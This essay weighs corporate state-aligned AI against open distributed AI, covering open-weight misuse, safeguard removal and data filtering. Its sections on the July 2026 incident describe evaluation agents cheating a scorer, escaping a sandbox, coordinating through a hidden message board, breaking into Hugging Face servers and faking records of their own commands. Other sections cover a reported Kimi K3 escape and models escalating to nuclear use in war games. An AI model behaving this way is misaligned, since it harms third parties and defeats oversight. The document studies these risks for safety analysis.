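Most token voting seems to be roughly this unequal or more so. The analytics company Chainalysis looked at ten large projects in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Because such figures count wallets instead of people, they can understate concentration when one person spreads tokens over many wallets, or overstate it when an exchange keeps thousands of customers' tokens in one wallet.

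Bittensor, the blockchain that rewarded participants in the Covenant-72B training run, is the most useful case for judging the open path because people already use it to organise AI work. It consists of many subnets, each with its own task. Participants called miners do the work, and validators rate it. Ratings from validators with larger stakes count for more, so stake affects who gets paid.

In *Bittensor Protocol: The Bitcoin in Decentralized Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analysed transactions from all 64 subnets then active. They found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated, and rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of people's work. A cap at the 88th percentile on how much stake counts would increase the number of wallets needed to form a majority in a typical subnet. Sun runs FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so the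 two had a reason to look for faults, but anyone can check the public records. Bittensor has since changed its token system and added subnets, so the distribution may now be different.

The blockchain Steem was taken over in early 2020 without anyone breaking its rules. Steem ran a social network and used delegated proof of stake, the election system planned for Goertzel's network. The entrepreneur Justin Sun (no relation to Jiahao Sun's project) bought the company behind Steem, along with its large holding of tokens. The elected operators froze those tokens to stop him from voting with them. Several exchanges then voted on his side with their customers' tokens, and within hours he had replaced all the leading operators.

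Within weeks, many of Steem's users copied the code and the records, left out Sun's tokens and started a new network called Hive. Being able to leave in this way is one of the best protections that members of an open network have against a rich minority.

Goertzel's design would weaken that protection. If a copy of the code is of little use outside his network, as he intends, honest members can't easily leave after a takeover either. They would need to persuade most of the network to move with them at the same time.

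A takeover might not cost much either, and a government could easily afford it. At the time of Goertzel's debate with Shapira, half of all ASI tokens would have cost about $270 million at the market price. Buying that many would raise the price steeply, but low voter turnout would reduce the number needed.

Goertzel proposes weighting votes by reputation, which would make it harder to simply buy votes. How well this works depends on how members earn their reputations. If they earn them by contributing computing power, the owners of large data centres will have the best reputations. If they earn them through other members' ratings, someone could create thousands of false members to give good ratings, and AI would make those false members very convincing. A network can prevent this by checking that each member is a real person, but many people choose such networks because they don't want to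 identify themselves.

### Does wide access check power?

Supporters of open models have a strong argument that openness avoids the danger of exclusive access, since no executive or general can be the only one with a model that everyone has. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments tools that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and let independent researchers test the models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties in many countries to keep their access to frontier AI, although companies could provide that access without publishing weights.

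The same argument applies between countries. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, for leaving out open models. It argues that rival states wouldn't wait passively while one country gained a permanent advantage. They have their own armies, hackers and computers, and with open models a year behind the frontier they could do a great deal to resist.

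The usual reply is that a model is worth most to whoever has the most computers to run it on. If a developer published a model better than any other and everyone switched to it, five companies would own the machines running 71% of the copies, based on ownership shares in late 2025. A university with a hundred chips would have the same model as Google, but Google could run millions of copies. A closed developer can also study everything that open developers publish and combine it with its own improvements, while outsiders learn much less about its methods.

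How much the number of machines matters depends on the task. A parliamentary committee that wants to check a defence budget might need one machine overnight. The ministry may have ten thousand, but they won't make the budget proportionally harder to read. Journalists, courts and auditors do a lot of work like this, and a good open model could help them considerably. In other contests, the advantage keeps growing with the number of machines, because an organisation that can run more copies of a model can search more software for flaws, write more propaganda or control more drones. A small opponent with the same model will usually lose these contests.

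Deterrence between states falls somewhere in the middle. Britain has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia, but a few can do enough damage to deter an attack. A country with an open model and modest computing power might be able to deter aggression in the same way, but citizens can't deter their own government like this.

Wide access can even make one of the three dangers worse. A ruler who wants an automated army needs a capable model that never refuses, and the ruler's engineers could make one from public weights without any developer's consent. The ruler would still need many weapons and computers, so this option is open mainly to people who already run a state.

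Publishing a model's weights also has a mixed effect on secret loyalties. It lets thousands of people look for odd behaviour, but a secret loyalty is easiest to find in the training data, which few developers besides the Allen Institute publish.

Open models are a good check on a company that wants to be the only one with strong AI, and a reasonable check on a foreign power with a narrow lead. They do much less to restrain a government that already controls an army and has most of the world's data centres on its territory. Restraining that government depends more on courts and legislatures, on which orders the military's AI will refuse, and on whether the institutions meant to supervise it have enough computing power of their own.

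## Safety under each path: experiments and incidents

Open models make it harder for one company to monopolise strong AI, but criminals can download them. Closed models are also dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, although nobody had told them to. Models from the Pentagon's main AI suppliers have been quick to use nuclear weapons in simulated wars.

### Misuse of published models

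Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, the UK AI Security Institute found that removing the safeguards can take only minutes. But many closed services also let customers retrain a model, and researchers removed the safeguards from both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama 2. That is a good argument for stricter control of retraining services but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a closed developer can inspect a customer's training data and close the account.

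Most safeguards teach a model to withhold knowledge it still has, which is why a little more training can undo them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the knowledge out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total, while a less strict version used a classifier to retain harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

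The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice exam, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less of this biology and were no worse at unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

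O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. However, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Collecting the right 300 million tokens would be harder for most attackers than paying for the chips.

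Filtering also did little to stop a model from answering when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked these answers, but no defence withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a long project, where a model could combine hundreds of passages and explain where an experiment went wrong.

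Researchers have since tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as a model with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the data hurt larger models more, and they needed more compute to regain the lost ability, but retraining restored almost all of it.

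A third approach separates dangerous knowledge from the rest of the model so that a developer can choose who gets it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could publish such a model without the virology module and give the full version only to vetted laboratories. Dario Amodei mentioned this research in his July post for Anthropic as a promising way to make open models safer. The approach would also make the open version deliberately weaker than the closed one.

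All these experiments used small models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that large may work out much of what a filter removed. The protein results suggest that greater size might instead make filtering more durable, but nobody has published a comparable test on a leading open model.

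### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and measured how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on compute but couldn't train such a model from scratch. The researchers acted as that team, using OpenAI's best training methods. The model's refusals fell to nearly zero, and its abilities were not harmed.

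They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to search the web. It still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged that o3 would not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking training achieved very little, and without hints the model couldn't complete any of the five simulated network attacks.

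OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open models. The company was judging its own product, but it disclosed that its method was biased against gpt-oss, because it compared a specially trained version of the model with ordinary versions of its rivals. Publishing gpt-oss therefore probably added even less risk than the scores suggest, though this also means that the open models already available were more dangerous than they looked.

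Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a worse flaw in comparing each new model with existing ones. A long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. DeepSeek's December policy, which makes publication easier when other developers have already published stronger models, has the same problem.

The findings about hacking also went out of date quickly. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. But an open model has now completed this kind of work from beginning to end, and less than a year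 earlier gpt-oss failed at it completely, though on different tests.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

Amodei's case that biology favours attackers depends mostly on time. His example of a slow defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the United States authorised its first vaccine eleven months later, which was very fast for a vaccine. A hypothetical epidemic that starts with 100 infections and doubles every week would reach 6.7 billion infections in 26 weeks if nothing slowed it down.

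Better AI could speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and vaccination would still take time. The uncertain part of Amodei's argument is how much a model helps the attacker. Growing and spreading a virus requires physical skills, which exam questions measure poorly. No biological attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of AI, so the evidence comes from tests on substitutes for the real task. Since a mistake could cause enormous and irreversible harm, it makes sense to demand better evidence before releasing a model strong in virology than before releasing one strong in accounting.

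In software, by contrast, a company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours. The best example for the open-weights side is still Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the July break-in, after closed models had blocked the work. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the closed models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did work in hours that would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside its systems.

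The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses open models in its own security work, argues in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that providers' safeguards mostly restrict people who obey the rules. OpenAI had turned off its own restrictions for the test that led to the attack, so the attacking models had fewer limits than the closed models available to the victim. But the firm prefers tiered access, in which verified professionals get fewer restrictions and are accountable for what they do. Closed developers could offer that without publishing anything, provided that a small company could get approval before it was under attack.

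Data from 2026 show that AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws people find. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also credits language models for the increase, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

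The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but this doesn't show that defenders are keeping up, because the total number of flaws has risen. If the share is constant, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled, from fewer than 700 of the 2025 total to 1,400 of 100,000.

Repairs are also much slower than discovery. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%. Microsoft can assign thousands of engineers to repairs, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

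These figures support the claim that AI helps defenders find problems, but they provide little evidence about open weights in particular, because Anthropic's models are closed and the totals don't show which models found the other flaws. An open model would be most useful to a defender who can't get suitable access to a closed one, as happened at Hugging Face. The same model also helps attackers look for unrepaired flaws.

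### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping from a developer's control. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block access to the internet and to other agents. But the agents could download software from a shared internal server.

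OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents, usually ones with tasks that were accidentally impossible, found traces of other agents on the shared server and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

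Most of the agents were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that proved a task was complete, and OpenAI's automatic scorer would apparently have accepted it. But the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the attack and of the warnings that came before it:

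| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but this led to no wider response |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing |
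| 8–10 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private code | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the test |

Experts disagree about what to call this. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer scientist Alan Woodward says the system hadn't gone rogue, because it cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI's later findings support him. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that models had sometimes been rewarded during training after exploiting flaws in their training environments. This explanation is more reassuring about the system's motives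 than about whether it can be controlled, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage either way, and ordinary cheating led hundreds of agents to commit what are serious crimes by human standards.

The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found faked results that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. All the examples METR saw were small tests. But people rely on these records to supervise AI, so more thorough falsification could hide an attack.

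### Did central control help?

Control of the model helped OpenAI much more with stopping the agents than with detecting them. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. It found one more version from the same family on 29 July, so even a single company took more than a week to find everything. With a published model, nobody could have done this, because copies would have been running on machines whose owners had no duty to respond to OpenAI.

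OpenAI was much worse at noticing the problem, despite owning the models, the machines and the records. It had warnings in May, June and early July, but connected its agents with the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's own defences caught the attack first, and they would have worked in the same way against an open model.

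Containment failed again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A network with thousands of independent owners would struggle to pause for eleven days, and stopping within 35 seconds would be harder still. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and a company under more pressure from its rivals or its government might not have paused.

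There is much less evidence about open models. The American firm Frontier Security said in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government environment for testing hacking skills (*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. Closed developers have the strongest models and test them intensively, while someone whose private copy of an open model misbehaved might never report it. The number of reported cases therefore doesn't show that closed models are more likely to escape.

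Goertzel's network would face a particular difficulty here because it depends on cooperation between agents, and METR found that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that none could have done alone. People could watch the messages in his network, which is an advantage over a secret message board, but the participants would still need a way to shut down a harmful group of agents when some owners disagreed or didn't respond.

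### What outsiders could see

METR and Redwood's researchers had unusually good access to OpenAI, spending six days there and receiving about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. However, OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could study, and it could remove any information that wasn't already public. The researchers didn't examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent another incident. METR also admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about the text, although it stood by its conclusions.

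The material was too large for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. Access to the records therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand them. Only OpenAI can run the internal model that did most of the damage. Publishing it would have let more researchers repeat the tests, but would also have made it available to anyone who wanted to attack Hugging Face again.

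METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much difference private evidence can make. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

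A closer relationship with the state could help or hinder outside scrutiny. Governments can demand records that a company would never volunteer, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. But if the agents had been working on a classified military project, the government might have kept the records secret, and the victim might never have learned who attacked it.

### Language models in simulated wars

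Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

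At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew time was running out. A safety test without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of the model.

The results aren't an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The sample is small, the models are no longer the best available, and having many nuclear options on the list may make a player more likely to use them. The games had no real casualties, and Payne didn't have human leaders play them for comparison. A government is more likely to use a model as an adviser than to let it launch missiles, though an adviser that never suggests a concession could still be dangerous in a crisis.

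Earlier studies give some reason to take the problem seriously. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models as leaders of imaginary countries and found that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. That is a warning for armies that want models to refuse less, as the Pentagon did in its dealings with OpenAI, although refusing a request and avoiding escalation are different skills. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in another war game. The models and experts often made similar choices, but the models' simulated players hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

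These experiments don't show that either path is safer, since an army can use an open model in the same role as a closed one. Close ties to developers may help an army test the model and correct its faults. With open weights, far more armies and armed groups would get the same advice, and many of them have no one qualified to check it.

### Do state ties make an arms race worse?

If each government believes that its rival's AI could bring permanent military superiority, each has a reason to move faster and test less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple version of this argument. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

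Suppose team A has a skill of 0.6 and team B has 0.5. If both are completely safe, A wins with a score of −0.4 against B's −0.5. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.8, which raises its score to −0.3 and creates a 20% chance of disaster. A can regain the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.85, which leaves both teams taking risks that neither would take without a competitor.

In this model, the danger can grow with the hostility between teams and with their number. Close ties to rival states would probably make teams more hostile, while the open path would add more of them. But the model assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If everyone can soon download something similar, teams gain less by taking risks, which is the best argument that open models would make a race less dangerous.

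Amodei's proposal to deny China advanced chips shows how hard it is to avoid this logic. Mishcon de Reya replies that Amodei's argument is about which state should have the capability, and that it may be sound American policy without being a safety argument. Officials in Beijing could easily see the restrictions as an American attempt to gain permanent military superiority.

The Hugging Face attack suggests another way that AI could start a conflict. For four days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face didn't know who had broken in. If AI agents from an American laboratory had instead broken into a Chinese military supplier, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, perhaps while the laboratory itself didn't know about it. Close ties between the laboratory and the Pentagon would make an innocent explanation harder to believe. A direct line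 between the two governments could help, but only if the laboratory knew what its agents were doing.

States can also agree on limits, which loose groups of volunteers can't do on behalf of everyone who holds a model. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because such weapons would threaten China too. That shared interest could also support a wider slowdown.

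The history of biological weapons is a reason for caution about agreements without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret programme for about two decades. The agreement between Biden and Xi has no inspections either. If frontier AI continues to need giant data centres, a few state-aligned developers would be easier to inspect than many independent ones, but this helps only if the states want an agreement.

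In the table, "strong" means real incidents or repeated tests support a claim, "weak" means the support comes from small experiments, simulations, theory or a single case, and "missing" means there is no direct evidence.

| Danger | State-aligned corporate path | Open, distributed path |
|---|---|---|
| Users misuse a model | Strong: a developer can suspend users and withdraw a closed model | Strong: nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove safeguards. Weak: filtering makes misuse harder |
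| A biological attack | Missing: no known attack succeeded because of AI | Missing: no known attack. Weak: attackers gain more than defenders |
| Hacking | Strong: AI finds flaws faster than people repair them | Strong: open models can carry out simulated attacks. Weak: openness helps defenders |
| Agents escape control | Strong: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Weak: Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a test |
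| Nobody can stop escaped agents | Strong: OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after missing several warnings | Missing: nobody has had to stop a widely copied model |
| Outsiders can't see the danger | Strong: developers limited what METR could study or publish | Weak: researchers can test the model, but not see how private copies behave |
| AI advice escalates a war | Weak: models escalated in simulations | Weak: the same simulations, with more possible users |
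| An arms race reduces safety | Weak: theory suggests that hostility adds to the risk | Weak: theory suggests that more competitors add to the risk |
| States fail to agree on limits | Weak: leaders have agreed on one narrow limit, without inspections | Missing: no agreement has covered independent groups |

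## Scenario studies and expert surveys: futures that fit neither path

Goertzel offers exactly two futures, so one realistic alternative is enough to refute him. Four prominent, detailed accounts from 2025 of how AI might develop all divide the future differently. They mostly distinguish scenarios by how fast AI improves, how many actors lead its development, or what kind of AI people choose to build.

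### Four ways to divide the future

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. They consulted experts, listed the main uncertainties about AI and looked for combinations that made sense. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is.

The "Big AI" scenario at first resembles the state-aligned path. American control of chips keeps China behind, deepfake crises push Washington towards restricting open models, and a few American companies come to dominate daily life and work. But in the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, these companies control AI so completely that even governments may be unable to challenge them. This future fits neither of Goertzel's paths, because he expects states to absorb the companies.

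Open models are most prominent in "The Plateau", where larger training runs stop producing much better AI. Developers turn to small models that run on phones and laptops, and volunteers adapt them for local needs. In one ending, this gives most people cheap and useful AI. In the other, a company publishes a strong agent four months after a closed rival's breakthrough, close to the real lag in 2026. A research group removes the agent's safeguards, a wave of hacking follows, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models. Open AI spreads in this scenario because frontier progress has slowed, whereas Goertzel expects his open network to reach AGI first.

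According to *The future of AI*, the web version of the study, the Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios both for their plausibility and as thought-provoking starting points for policy. The scenarios are therefore not equally likely futures.

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The study's eight scenarios vary in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains from it. In one, the United States leads a coalition of democracies, and in another the AI takes control. State-aligned companies fit easily into the centralised scenarios. Open networks would fit the decentralised ones, but so would many competing companies that publish nothing.

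The Foresight Institute asked whether anyone needs to build AGI at all. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios using interviews with experts and several rounds of comments. In the "tool AI" scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act alone, and these provide many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. The other scenario follows d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technology.

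The d/acc scenario is the closest of these to Goertzel's open path, but Goertzel wants AI in general to advance faster, while Buterin wants society's defences to improve before the dangers arrive. Tool AI is compatible with either of Goertzel's paths, since a state-aligned company and an open network could each choose to build tools instead of independent agents.

Thirteen people contributed to each Foresight scenario, and Buterin was one of those who worked on d/acc. Supporters of an idea can often explain well how it could work, but they aren't the best judges of whether it will happen. Foresight partly addressed this by posting questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about milestones in both scenarios. But a forecast for one milestone is weak evidence about a whole scenario, and the $5,000 in prizes rewarded good comments, not accurate predictions.

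*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a blog post that invites applications for Foresight's grants, places AI futures on a scale. At one end, a single world authority controls a superintelligent system. At the other, many people, organisations and AI agents cooperate under shared rules. A few nationalised projects, or a mixture of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups, would fall in between. The post favours more attention to the decentralised end, partly because a country that expects a rival to gain permanent control might attack first. Many futures on this scale fall between Goertzel's two.

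### *AI 2027* compared with events

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a single story with two endings, in April 2025. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, drawing on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and grows closer to the White House and the Pentagon, while China brings its leading developers into one national project. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its models safer, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give it most of its American rivals' computing power. Both endings are versions of the state-aligned path, and open models hardly matter in either.

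| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026 | The Pentagon announced contracts with four AI companies in July 2025 |
| China concentrates its leading AI work in one national project from mid-2026 | Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI remain separate companies and publish weights |
| The leading public model of late 2025 takes 10^27 operations to train | Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 |
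| AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 | Not yet due |

The co-authors later graded their own numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they forecast. Their political predictions matter more for the two-futures claim and have a mixed record. American military contracts came earlier than they expected, but there is no public sign of the Chinese merger. China could be running a secret project, as Dario Amodei fears, but that would be different from absorbing the companies whose models everyone can see.

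Özcan and colleagues also overestimated how much computing power training would need, at least for Anthropic. They imagined that the largest public models would take well over 10^27 operations to train by mid-2026. Other companies may have used that much, so the comparison isn't exact. But if scenario writers generally assume more compute than developers need, they will tend to underestimate how many groups can reach the frontier.

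A detailed scenario is nearly always less likely than it feels. If a story needs ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This counts against treating *AI 2027* as a forecast, but it is less of a problem for testing Goertzel's claim that there are only two options, because an alternative with an 11% chance would still be worth taking seriously. However, a scenario can't establish by itself that its chance is 11% and not 0.1%.

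### What 272 experts expected

Surveys can at least collect probability estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round.

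The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and again assuming that both took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the averages for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

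| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Centralisation of power came fourth, but only 0.02 points behind the top three, so its exact rank means little. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts also expected precautions to help less with centralisation than with races. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes can't easily change.

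The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. An average of 18% could mean that everyone said 18%, or that a third said 50% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions differed most about the chance of extreme outcomes, and that centralisation of power was among the harder cases because there are no past examples to base a rate on. The 95% confidence interval for the centralisation average is 12.1% to 24.8%.

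These numbers may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Most participants were from Europe and North America, so the study is a poor guide to opinion in China.

Even perfectly calibrated answers wouldn't show which path is more likely, because the survey's definition of centralisation covers any group that gains power or wealth through AI. A president, a company and a few rich token holders would all count. The definition also includes greater inequality, a much milder problem than a coup. A more useful survey would ask experts to divide 100 points among the state-aligned path, the open path, a mixture of the two and several named alternatives.

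### An agreed slowdown

The most prominent alternative is for the leading developers to slow down together. In October 2025 a group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders called for a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from inside the industry dated 28 July 2026, makes the milder request that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary.

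The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. All worked for companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that other senior executives had signed too. It is unusual for an industry's own staff to ask for the ability to slow development, though they did not ask for an actual slowdown.

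The main obstacle to a slowdown is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

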